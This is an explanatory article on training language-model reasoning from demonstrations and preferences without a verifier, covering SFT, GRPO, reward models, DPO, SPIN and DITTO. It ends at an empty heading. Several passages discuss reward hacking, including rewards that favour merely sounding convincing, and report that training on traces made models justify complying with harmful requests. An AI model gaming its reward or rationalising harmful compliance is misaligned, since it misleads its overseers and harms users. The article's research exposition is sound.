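# Training language models to reason from demonstrations and preferences, without a verifier

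## Training a model to reason when no program can check its answers

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work before it gives an answer. This work, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of tokens (the word-pieces a language model reads and writes). Developers train most reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program called a verifier checks which attempts ended in a correct answer, and an update makes those attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics and programming, where verifiers are easy to write. It does not extend directly to analytical writing, open-ended research or financial analysis, where nobody can specify in full what makes an answer good. However, experts have written many answers to problems in these fields, and sometimes there is a record of which of two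 answers people preferred. The methods below try to train reasoning from these answers and preferences instead.

### Three tasks and what it takes to check them

Tasks differ a good deal in how much a program can check. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) tested their training method on three tasks that cover most of this range.

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which players combine four integers to make 24. Given 3, 3, 8 and 8, most people need a while to find 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). A few lines of code can confirm that the expression equals 24 and uses each number once. The code needs no answer key, and it accepts solutions that nobody has written down.

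DeepMath is a collection of hard problems from general mathematics. Checking a proposed answer often means solving the problem again from scratch, so a program can verify answers only by comparing them with those a mathematician has already supplied in the dataset. If the demonstrated answers are short and unique, the training data contain everything such a program would need, even if the developer never runs one. Good results from training "without a verifier" on such data are therefore weaker evidence about tasks where no answer key could exist.

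A poem can differ from an expert's in every line and be just as good, so a program can't grade it by comparing the two. Cai and colleagues therefore had to use a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, to judge the results. Similarly, a program could check a sum or a quotation in a research analysis, but not whether the argument holds.

### Training with a verifier

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. A *rollout* is one sampled attempt at the question, made up of a reasoning trace and an answer.

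Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects demonstrations, each a question paired with an expert's answer, and adjusts the policy to give a higher probability to each token of the answer, given the question and the expert's earlier tokens. This is the same next-token prediction used in pretraining, but on better-chosen text. A known weakness of SFT is that the policy always continues an expert's text during training, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes.

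Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the policy on its own rollouts. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of asking for the sum of all primes below 20. The policy writes its reasoning and puts its final answer in a box. A short pattern-matching script extracts the answer, and the reward is 1 if the answer equals 77 and 0 otherwise. Code is checked with unit tests, which run the function on known inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones.

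Most of the methods in this field borrow their optimiser from RLVR. It is called GRPO, for group relative policy optimization, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. For each question the policy produces a group of rollouts, each of which receives a reward r. The *advantage* of rollout i is its reward relative to the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

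*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the version with a verifier, in which every r is 1 or 0. Suppose four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct rollout and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, with a clipping rule to keep any token's probability from changing too much at once. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so a bad step in a rollout that reached the right answer is reinforced as much as a good one.

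If all four rollouts are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is why many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, as Lambert reports. Rare successes get large advantages. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, and a single success among 64 would have an advantage of about 7.9. Some later variants drop the division by the standard deviation, because dividing gives extra weight to questions where nearly all the rollouts are right or nearly all are wrong.

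GRPO's formula accepts any number as a reward, so the reward does not have to come from a verifier. *DeepSeekMath* used rewards from a trained model, and accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. GRPO can also be used on poems, but the formula does not ensure that the reward measures how good a poem is.

That worry explains the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and developers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward:

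maximise: expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. A larger β keeps the policy closer to it; *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. The penalty guards against *reward hacking*, in which the policy learns to produce outputs that score well without being good. According to Lambert, many reasoning models are now trained without the penalty, partly because a verifier's check is harder to exploit than a learned score. That reason does not apply to training without a verifier.

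### Learning from comparisons

A preference pair consists of two answers to one question and a label saying which is better. The usual way to turn such labels into a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden score r and assumes that

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted chance that a judge prefers answer 1 is about 82%. Adding ten to both scores does not change this prediction. The scores compare answers to the same question and have no absolute meaning.

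A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs such a score. To fit it, the developer minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the judge's choice. In the example, the loss is about 0.20 if the judge preferred answer 1 and about 1.70 if not, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. The fitted model can then score new rollouts, and GRPO or a similar algorithm can train the policy on those scores. When people supply the labels, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs to adjust the policy's probabilities directly, without a separate reward model.

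RLHF needs no verifier, but it has two problems. Cai and colleagues point out that collecting human preferences is slow and expensive, while demonstrations already exist in bulk, for instance as highly upvoted answers on the Stack Exchange question sites. A learned score is also easy to exploit. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on one of the first openly released reasoning models, describes keeping neural reward models out of the training on reasoning tasks because they proved susceptible to reward hacking in large runs. The rewards for those tasks came from fixed rules, which gave equal weight to a correct answer and to placing the reasoning between designated tags.

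### The reasoning that a demonstration leaves out

A demonstration usually shows the answer but not the thinking behind it. A published poem comes without its drafts, and a financial analysis without the hypotheses the analyst tried and dropped. If the developer runs SFT directly on such data, the policy learns to produce the answer straight away instead of reasoning first.

It would be better to let the policy reason first and train it so that the expert's answer becomes likely afterwards. Write q for the question, a for the expert's answer and z for a reasoning trace. The quantity to increase is

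p(a | q) = Σ_z p(a, z | q)

where the sum runs over every trace that the policy could possibly write. Take a toy case with only three traces. The policy writes them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and after them it gives the expert's answer with probabilities 0.01, 0.2 and 0.9. The sum is 0.006 + 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.156. More than half of the total comes from the trace that the policy writes least often, and good training would make that trace more common.

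Nobody can compute this sum for real traces, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 different traces of a thousand tokens each. Averaging over a sample of traces gives an estimate, but a poor one if the useful traces are rare, as they are in the toy case. Cai and colleagues take this intractability as the starting point for their approach, and the other methods that train reasoning from answers alone also have to get around it.

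Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't require knowing how probable any particular answer was. The policy samples a trace and an answer, the verifier checks the answer, and the trace before it gets the credit. Without a verifier, the developer could compare samples with an expert's work, but a sampled poem will almost never match the expert's poem word for word, so the developer needs another way to decide which traces deserve credit.

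### Where the methods come from

Researchers in robotics and control met a similar problem before language models could reason. They had recordings of skilled behaviour but no formula for what made it skilled. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out an approach called inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from the behaviour and leaves imitation to a later step. In principle an inferred reward is more useful than a copy of the behaviour, because it can train an agent in a new environment. But the problem is underdetermined because many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, as Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) explain in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward of zero everywhere fits all of them, since it makes every behaviour optimal. A later version resolves the ambiguity by choosing the reward that requires the fewest assumptions beyond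 the evidence, but it has to solve a whole reinforcement learning problem within each step.

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon found a cheaper route in 2016 with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). It trains two models against each other. A discriminator D estimates the probability that an action came from the expert, and the policy tries to raise that estimate for its own actions:

min over policy, max over D: E_expert[log D] + E_policy[log(1 − D)]

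With unlimited data and computation, the policy matches the expert's distribution exactly and D outputs 0.5 for everything. As Yu and colleagues note, D then contains no reward to extract and reuse. A policy that reaches this target behaves just like the demonstrators, so exceeding them would require something other than this objective.

Preference learning took shape a year later, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which was better. A reward predictor learned from these choices while the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward. Researchers began applying the idea to language models in 2019, and in 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT established the sequence of SFT, reward model training and reinforcement learning that ChatGPT then made famous.

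OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, were both trained heavily with verifiable rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how a preliminary version of R1, called R1-Zero, skipped SFT and learned only from rule-based rewards. These rewards checked correctness by matching answers and executing code, and checked that the model used the required reasoning tags. R1 added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety only in its last stage, when, according to the survey, the earlier stages had made its reasoning robust enough to withstand them. Preferences therefore refined a model that had already learned to reason from verifiable rewards, and it is harder to teach the reasoning itself through demonstrations or preferences.

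How hard it is to train a model to reason without a checker depends partly on what the model can already do. *Elicitation* is training that brings out an ability the model largely has, rather than teaching it a new one. Lambert, who has argued that post-training works this way, cites a small open model, OLMoE Instruct, whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed only the training that follows pretraining. He thinks this view is likely to hold for lighter training recipes but not for the compute-heavy ones behind frontier models. If training mostly elicits existing abilities, a modest set of expert answers might be enough, and the experts' own skill need not limit the result. If the ability is missing, the model has to learn it from the data, and it can learn rather little from answers without reasoning. Researchers disagree about how much base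 models can already do.

The problem also matters for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. A unit test's result does not depend on how easy the code is to read. Without such a test, the feedback is only as good as the expert's answers or the judge's ability to assess the work. A policy rewarded for convincing a reader can earn more reward by reasoning better or by merely sounding as if it does, and the reward alone does not distinguish the two. Training reasoning from demonstrations would widen the range of work that AI systems can do well, but it does not by itself provide a way to check that work.

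### The training signals to choose from

Without a verifier, a developer can choose from five main kinds of signal. They differ in the data they need and in whether the policy learns from its own rollouts, as it does in RLVR. The critic in the table is a model that trains alongside the policy, as in RARO, Cai and colleagues' method. A judge scores or compares answers but does not train against the policy.

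| Training signal | Data it needs | What the training rewards | Learns from the policy's own rollouts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SFT) | Demonstrations. To teach reasoning, also the expert's trace or one that a model writes afterwards | Each token of the demonstration | No |
| Offline preference pairs (DPO) | Two answers per question and a label. With demonstrations only, the expert's answer can be the preferred one and a sampled answer the rejected one | A wider gap in probability between the preferred and the rejected answer | Only if the developer samples fresh pairs between rounds |
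| Trained critic | Demonstrations; answers alone are enough | Answers that the critic takes for the expert's, or rates as highly | Yes |
| Likelihood reward | Demonstrations; answers alone are enough | Traces after which the policy gives the expert's answer a high probability | Yes |
| Outside judge | Questions and a capable judge, often with a scoring rubric or a reference answer. A reward model also needs preference pairs | Answers that the judge scores highly | Yes |

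## Preparing demonstrations and imitating them

Imitation is the simplest of these signals. Critics and likelihood rewards also start from demonstrations, so a developer using any of them has to decide early on who writes the demonstrations, whether they include the reasoning, how many to collect and which to discard. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and the studies usually used one to do so.

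### Human or model demonstrators

Human experts are the natural source of demonstrations where no verifier exists, because the abilities of current models don't limit their work. For their poetry task, Cai and colleagues took roughly 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's collection and had GPT-5 write a short request that each poem could have answered. The same method would presumably work for essays or analysts' reports, but it supplies only the request, not the reasoning that led to the finished text.

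A model used as the demonstrator writes out its reasoning for every question, and the developer can sample another attempt when one looks poor. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Qwen's accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%.

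Training on another model's outputs is called distillation. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier findings that the teacher's performance caps the student's, and that a student can overfit to its teacher's flaws. Distilling from R1 also doesn't fully remove the need for a verifier, because R1 learned to reason from verifiable rewards and a student that copies its traces benefits from them indirectly.

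Direct comparisons favour demonstrations written by models over those written by people, but the comparisons are confounded. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared training Qwen3-14B-Base on human solutions with training it on solutions from a larger Qwen model. Both sets covered the same 20,000 mathematics questions, and neither included exploratory reasoning. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 77.8% to 74.8% after training on the human solutions and rose to 82.4% after training on the model's. On coding problems, training on the human solutions cut accuracy from 37.5% to 20.4%. But the human solutions were short and some skipped steps, while an answer checker had removed every wrong solution from the model's set. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using hastily written solutions than against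 using human experts, and a developer who commissions new demonstrations can ask for every step.

### What SFT teaches from answers, traces and rationales

Write y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the demonstration. SFT minimises

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The formula stays the same whatever the demonstration contains, but the result does not.

Training on answers alone teaches no reasoning, but it can still raise accuracy. Cai and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown answers, and its accuracy rose from 2.0% to 40.7%. Its accuracy was the same with a limit of 256 tokens or 4,096, because it had not learned to use the extra tokens. On DeepMath, training on answers alone raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 29.6% to 35.7% but did not improve the 3B and 7B models.

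If the demonstration includes a trace, the loss covers it too. With 4,000 tokens of reasoning and 20 of answer, more than 99% of the terms in the sum belong to the reasoning, so the policy mostly learns how the demonstrator reasons. Ren and colleagues trained on the same questions and written solutions with and without the preceding trace. Their 14B model scored 66.0% on AIME 2024 with traces and 17.0% without them, compared with 14.7% before training.

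The traces also had drawbacks. The model followed instructions slightly better when trained without them. Training on traces also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, often after writing a justification such as "for educational purposes" in its reasoning. Ren and colleagues found patterns of this kind in 67.3% of responses to harmful requests after training with traces, 31.0% after training without them and 6.3% in the base model. A developer who adds reasoning traces to a dataset should retest refusals, even if the traces contain only mathematics.

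Developers who have expert answers but no reasoning traces can use rationalization, in which a model writes the missing reasoning. They then run SFT on the question, the reasoning and the answer, in that order. The best-known version is STaR, published by Eric Zelikman and colleagues in 2022. The model first tries each problem unaided and keeps the reasoning that reaches the known answer. When it fails, it is given the answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The model is then trained on the reasoning it has kept, and the cycle repeats. As a baseline, Cai and colleagues used a simpler version in which the starting model wrote a rationale for every expert answer.

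The difficulty is that the model is given the answer before it writes the rationale. Take a Countdown puzzle with the numbers 19, 11, 48 and 6, and the answer 48 ÷ (19 − (11 + 6)). A natural rationale is 11 + 6 = 17, then 19 − 17 = 2, then 48 ÷ 2 = 24. These steps are all correct, but they don't explain why anyone would start by adding 11 and 6. Someone who doesn't know the answer would have to try combinations and discard those that fail, and the rationale includes none of that search.

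Results for rationalization are mixed. On Countdown it reached 12.5%, far below the 40.7% from answers alone, and Cai and colleagues suspect that the starting model could not write good rationales. Their DeepMath results fit that explanation, since rationalization lowered the 3B model's score from 39.4% to 32.3% but raised the 7B model's from 44.2% to 48.6%. On poetry it scored below plain SFT at every size. Rationalization seems worth trying with a capable model on problems where the answer follows from an argument, but less promising where finding the answer takes a search. *SkillFactory* (2025) addresses the missing search through self-distillation, using training data from the model itself to teach it to check its results and retry. The trained models did both more often than before, particularly on tasks outside their training.

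### Why imitation gives no practice at recovery

SFT trains the policy only on the demonstrator's text, so the policy's mistakes can build up when it generates its own traces. If it goes wrong on 1% of its steps and cannot recover, only about 37% of its traces are still sound after 100 steps (0.99^100).

Traces that include mistakes and corrections help because they show how to notice an error and go back. But the errors are the demonstrator's, and a small model makes different ones. SFT doesn't train the model on its own attempts and their outcomes. Reinforcement learning does, which is why Cai and colleagues combine it with demonstrations instead of using SFT alone.

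Deng and colleagues tried a compromise that they call supervised reinforcement learning. They cut each of R1's written solutions into steps and show the policy the question and the first few. The policy thinks in its own words and then writes the next step, and the reward measures how closely the wording of that step matches the expert's:

R = 2M ÷ T

Here M is the amount of matching text and T is the combined length of the two steps. Two steps of 50 characters each that share 40 characters would earn 0.8. The reward doesn't depend on the thinking, so the policy can reason in whatever style works. The policy gets a graded signal even when it cannot solve the whole problem, and the reward needs no answer checker. The method clearly beat SFT on hard mathematics problems. It only partly solves the problem of recovery, though. The earlier steps still come from the expert, so the policy practises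 choosing a good next step after correct ones rather than repairing a bad one of its own.

### Which parts of a trace matter

In the most informative experiment on this, Li and colleagues damaged their training data on purpose. They took 4,618 mathematics traces with correct answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, and made altered copies. To change the content, they swapped in traces that ended in wrong answers, replaced digits at random, or removed sentences with phrases like "wait" and "let me think again". To change the order and connection of steps, they used another model to split each trace at each point of backtracking, self-checking or change of approach. They then shuffled the steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other traces, leaving the final written solution intact. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version and averaged its accuracy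 over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% |
| Intact | 66.3% |
| All with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All "wait"-type sentences removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, written solution kept | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

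Wrong answers in the demonstrations lowered scores by about three points, while shuffling the traces eliminated the whole gain. Models trained on shuffled traces still sounded as if they were reasoning, but more than 92% of their responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Models trained on transplanted steps would write "Case 2" without a Case 1. Both had learned the vocabulary of self-correction without learning to correct themselves, so judging them by the style of their traces would have been misleading.

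The paper's subtitle overstates the result by claiming that structure matters and content does not. Accuracy collapsed when every digit was random, presumably because the model had learned to write random digits. The wrong-answer traces came from a strong reasoning model, and many of their steps may have been sound. The student also already knew a lot of mathematics. Li and colleagues got similar results when they updated fewer than 5% of its parameters, which suggests that it learned a way of working from the traces but little new knowledge. Small differences in the table mean little, since one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on that benchmark. The results do support the narrower conclusion that, for a model that knows the subject, a useful trace is one in which each step responds to the steps before it.

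In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked which habits a model needs before reinforcement learning can improve it. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with a verifier. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failed approaches, while Llama mostly did not.

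So they primed Llama with a small amount of SFT on Countdown traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to display such habits, then ran the reinforcement learning again. Llama matched or overtook Qwen. Traces that all ended in wrong solutions worked just as well as correct ones. Llama stayed at 30–35% when primed with empty traces or with traces padded to the same length with placeholder tokens, so extra room to write did not explain the improvement.

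The wrong-answer result shows that demonstrations can supply habits for later training with a verifier to build on. A verifier supplied the reward in the second stage, so that stage could correct any bad arithmetic the priming had taught. The three-point loss that Li and colleagues measured is better evidence about training without a verifier at any stage, because no reinforcement learning followed their SFT. A second experiment by Gandhi and colleagues may be more useful to a developer without a verifier. They used a language model to select web pages on mathematics that contained checking, backtracking and similar habits, and to rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. Further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text also brought Llama up to Qwen's level after reinforcement learning, but a matched set of pages without the habits did not.

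Work from 2026 supports the emphasis on structure, with some conditions. Ren and colleagues trained models on 20,000 Countdown traces, which contain no mathematics beyond arithmetic. Their 14B model rose from 77.8% to 91.5% on MATH500. Training it on written solutions to real mathematics problems, without traces, raised it only to 82.4%. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that started out weaker at reasoning, rose only from 53.7% to 54.5% with the Countdown traces. Search habits seem to help only if the model has knowledge to apply them to. Ren and colleagues also describe a concurrent study of correct traces, in which models learned to explore inefficiently from traces with many branches, while traces that converged sooner transferred better. So a developer should not pick traces just because they have the most backtracking.

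### How many examples

Two projects from 2025 argued for very small datasets. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 examples and reported 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. An earlier model trained on about a hundred times as much data had scored 6.5% and 59.2%. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning traces and controlled how long it could reason at test time.

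Ye and colleagues explain their result as elicitation. They think a modern model has already learned the relevant mathematics in pretraining, and a few good examples act as templates for using it. They chose questions that were difficult, unfamiliar and varied. According to the survey *Stop Overthinking* (2025), they chose solutions that were clearly organised, gave helpful guidance through the argument and were thoroughly checked.

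If this explanation is right, small datasets should fail where the ability is missing, and there is evidence that they do. When Deng and colleagues ran SFT on a version of the s1 data with traces from R1, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct performed worse than before. Li and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 17,000 traces, and seven improved noticeably, but by very different amounts. Fine-tuning gave roughly the accuracy that the models would have had before fine-tuning if a perfect checker had picked the best of 2 to 16 attempts. The models that improved therefore seem to have learned to do reliably what they could already do occasionally. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than 10% of a set of olympiad problems in eight attempts, gained almost nothing from the traces.

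More data still helps, with diminishing returns. Training Li and colleagues' 32B model on 16,000 traces raised its average accuracy from 54.2% to 69.4%, and larger sets raised it further. Repeating the data also helps. Ren and colleagues compared one pass through 20,000 examples with eight passes through 2,500, using the same number of updates and the same batch size. Accuracy on AIME was 48.0% with the larger set and 61.7% with the smaller one. Eight passes through the full set, with a batch eight times as large, reached 66.0%. A developer with money for only a few thousand good demonstrations should therefore train on them for several passes before concluding that there are too few.

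Developers can also easily stop training too early. On many benchmarks, Ren and colleagues saw performance fall at first and then rise above its starting point, while responses grew much longer and then shortened again. A developer can track response length without a verifier, and responses that stay long suggest that the model is still copying the surface of the traces. In their smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, responses stayed long and performance did not show these gains.

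### Filtering without a checker, and checking without noticing

The usual filter runs every trace through a verifier and keeps those with correct answers. For their main dataset, Li and colleagues checked mathematics answers by exact matching and programming answers by running the code. Ren and colleagues used an answer-matching program. Judging by the three-point loss in the table, leaving out this filter should do little harm if the demonstrator is strong. Reading a sample of traces for steps that don't follow from one another is probably a better use of a reviewer's time than looking for wrong final answers. Difficulty can also be judged without an answer key. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate each problem.

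Filtering LIMO's questions did require answers, because measuring a model's success rate means grading its attempts. Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems, removed those that a 7B mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only those on which much stronger reasoning models, including R1, had low success rates. Training on the resulting 817 examples takes little compute, but finding them took a great deal of verification.

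RARO's experiments similarly used verification to prepare demonstrations, although the training reward never used a verifier. Cai and colleagues generated Countdown puzzles by exhaustive search, had GPT-5 solve them and discarded those it could not solve. That left about 131,000 puzzles, each with a correct demonstration. For DeepMath, they used the dataset's answer key as the demonstrations and discarded its example traces, which makes the task harder but just as easy to check.

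A verifier also helped choose the reported models. For every method, including SFT and rationalization, the reported model was the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training) with the best validation score. That score came from a verifier on Countdown and DeepMath, and from GPT-5 acting as a judge on poetry. The comparison between methods is still fair, since all of them had the same help. But a developer with no verifier couldn't select checkpoints this way, and selection can matter a good deal, because the validation score on poetry went up and down during RARO's training. Of the three datasets, poetry comes closest to being free of verification, because people wrote the poems and nobody had marked them right or wrong.

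None of this makes a dataset bad to train on, but a developer should know about it. These questions should find most hidden verifiers:

1. Why is each question in the dataset? If the developer kept or dropped questions according to whether a model solved them, something graded the attempts.
2. Would two experts working separately give the same answer, down to the number or the word? If so, the demonstrations double as an answer key, as DeepMath's do.
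3. Did anyone remove demonstrations for being wrong, and how did they know? An editor's opinion or a count of upvotes is a preference. A unit test is a verifier. Putting the rejected examples back and retraining would show how much the filter contributed.
4. How did the demonstrator learn to reason? Traces from R1 carry the effects of its verifiable rewards into any subject, including ones that no program can check.
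5. What had the starting model already trained on? An earlier round of RLVR may have taught it the reasoning that the demonstrations later seem to bring out.
6. What decides when training stops, which checkpoint survives and which settings win? A verifier that scores only the validation set still steers the result. One that scores only the final test, after all these choices, does not.

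## Turning demonstrations into preference pairs

SFT raises the probability of the expert's answer but doesn't use what the model would have written instead. A preference pair uses both answers. In the simplest conversion, the developer takes a question from the demonstrations, samples an answer from the model and labels the expert's answer as the better one. Nobody has to read either answer, because the label depends only on which one the expert wrote. The developer can then train on the pairs with DPO, which doesn't require sampling during training.

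### From a reward to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective that RLHF maximises: expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. For any reward r, the policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

p*(a | q) = p_ref(a | q) × exp(r(q, a) ÷ β) ÷ Z(q)

This is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled according to its reward. If β is 0.1 and one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's is multiplied by e, or about 2.7. Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which has too many terms to compute in practice.

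Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(q, a) = β log[p*(a | q) ÷ p_ref(a | q)] + β log Z(q)

The Bradley-Terry model predicts a preference from the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair belong to the same question, so β log Z(q) appears in both rewards and cancels. The prediction then depends only on probabilities that the developer can compute. Write Δ_w for the change in the winning answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, and Δ_l for the same change in the losing answer. Fitting the policy to the labels means minimising

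loss = −log σ(β × (Δ_w − Δ_l)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the expert's answer by 2 and lowers that of the model's answer by 5. The gap between the two changes is then 7, and β times the gap is 0.7. Since σ(0.7) is about 0.67, the loss is about 0.40.

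Each update pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, with a weight that shrinks as the gap widens. In the example, the weight has fallen from 0.50 to 0.33 of its maximum. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

"Direct Preference Optimization" introduces DPO for pairs in which both answers come from the same SFT model and a person chooses between them. Where that model isn't available, the paper recommends first training the reference model on the winning answers, to reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the source of the answers. Running SFT on the demonstrations before DPO also reduces this mismatch for expert answers, but can't remove it entirely. Learning any consistent difference in quality, length or punctuation between the expert's writing and the model's lowers the loss.

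### When both answers become less likely

Now suppose that the log-probability of the expert's answer falls by 2 and that of the model's answer falls by 9. The gap is still 7 and the loss still 0.40, but the expert's answer is now about seven times less likely than before training, and the model's about 8,000 times less likely. Other answers must become more likely to make up the difference, and the loss on this pair does not depend on which ones.

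*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this fall in the winning answer's probability *likelihood displacement* and traces it to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model. In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Filtering out the pairs with the most similar representations largely prevented this.

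Reasoning tasks produce many such pairs because a right and a wrong solution can share most of their text. In Countdown, 48 ÷ (19 − (11 + 6)) equals 24 and 48 ÷ (19 − 11) + 6 equals 12, though the two expressions differ only in their parentheses.

The usual remedy is to add an SFT term for the winning answer. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

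loss = DPO loss − α × log p(winner | q) ÷ (number of tokens in the winner)

For example, an expert answer of 50 tokens might have a log-probability of −40 under the reference model. With α set to 1, if training raises that log-probability by 2, the SFT term adds 38 ÷ 50 = 0.76 and the total loss is 1.16. If training lowers it by 2, the SFT term adds 0.84 and the total is 1.24. The combined loss is lower when the expert answer becomes more likely, whereas the DPO loss is 0.40 in both cases. The SFT term also keeps raising the expert answer's log-probability after the gap between the preferred and rejected answers has widened and the DPO updates have become small.

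Pang and colleagues tested the term on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. After one round of training on the same pairs, Llama-2-70B-Chat scored 73.1% with the term and 61.8% without it. The winners' log-probability fell during plain DPO but rose with the term. Running SFT on the winners before plain DPO gave 60.3%, so an earlier SFT stage did not replace the term. SFT on the winners alone gave 65.2% and raised the losers' probability almost as much as the winners', so training against the losers also helped.

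### Repeating the conversion: SPIN and DITTO

After a round of DPO, the model makes different mistakes, so pairs built from its old answers become less useful. Two methods from 2024 therefore sample new losing answers as training proceeds.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, called their method SPIN. It starts from a model that has already had SFT. In each iteration, the current model answers questions from the SFT dataset, the demonstrated answer wins every pair and the model trains on the pairs with a DPO-style loss. The updated model then writes the losing answers for the next iteration and also serves as its reference model. If each iteration finds the best possible policy, the update is

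p_new(a | q) ∝ p_old(a | q) × [p_expert(a | q) ÷ p_old(a | q)]^(1/λ)

where λ plays the part of DPO's β. With λ = 1 the policy would match the experts in one iteration, and a larger λ gives smaller steps. Once p_old equals p_expert, the ratio is 1 and the policy stops changing. Chen and colleagues prove that training settles only at this point, and they acknowledge that the demonstrations therefore set a ceiling on performance.

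SPIN raised a 7B chat model's average over six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The first iteration added 2.66 points, the second 1.32 and later ones less. Further SFT on the same dataset added less than one point. Training longer within the first iteration did not match the gain from a second iteration, which suggests that generating new losing answers mattered. GSM8K was among the benchmarks that improved most, but the demonstrations were general conversations, so SPIN probably brought out mathematical ability the model already had. The conversations came from OpenAI's models, although the paper describes its target data as human.

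*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to fewer than ten demonstrations. With so few, a model trained to prefer the expert's answers over its own latest ones soon overfits. The paper's method, DITTO, also keeps answers from earlier versions of the model. It ranks the expert's answers first, then the current model's, then those of earlier versions from newest to oldest. In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare the expert with the current model, 20% compare the expert with an earlier version, and 10% compare a later version with an earlier one. Comparing versions assumes that the model keeps improving, which Shaikh and colleagues usually observed but cannot guarantee. Unlike SPIN, DITTO keeps the SFT model as its reference throughout.

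On Mistral 7B, DITTO's win rate averaged 11 points higher than SFT's and 20 points higher than SPIN's. The tasks were to write emails, articles and blog posts in the style of particular authors, so these results provide little evidence about reasoning.

Shaikh and colleagues also prove that DITTO can exceed its demonstrator if, roughly, the best available policy is sufficiently better than the demonstrations and the trained policy comes close enough to that best policy. But the labels don't help the policy get past the expert's level, because they always mark the expert's answer as preferred, even when the policy has written a better one.

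### Labels that depend on the answer

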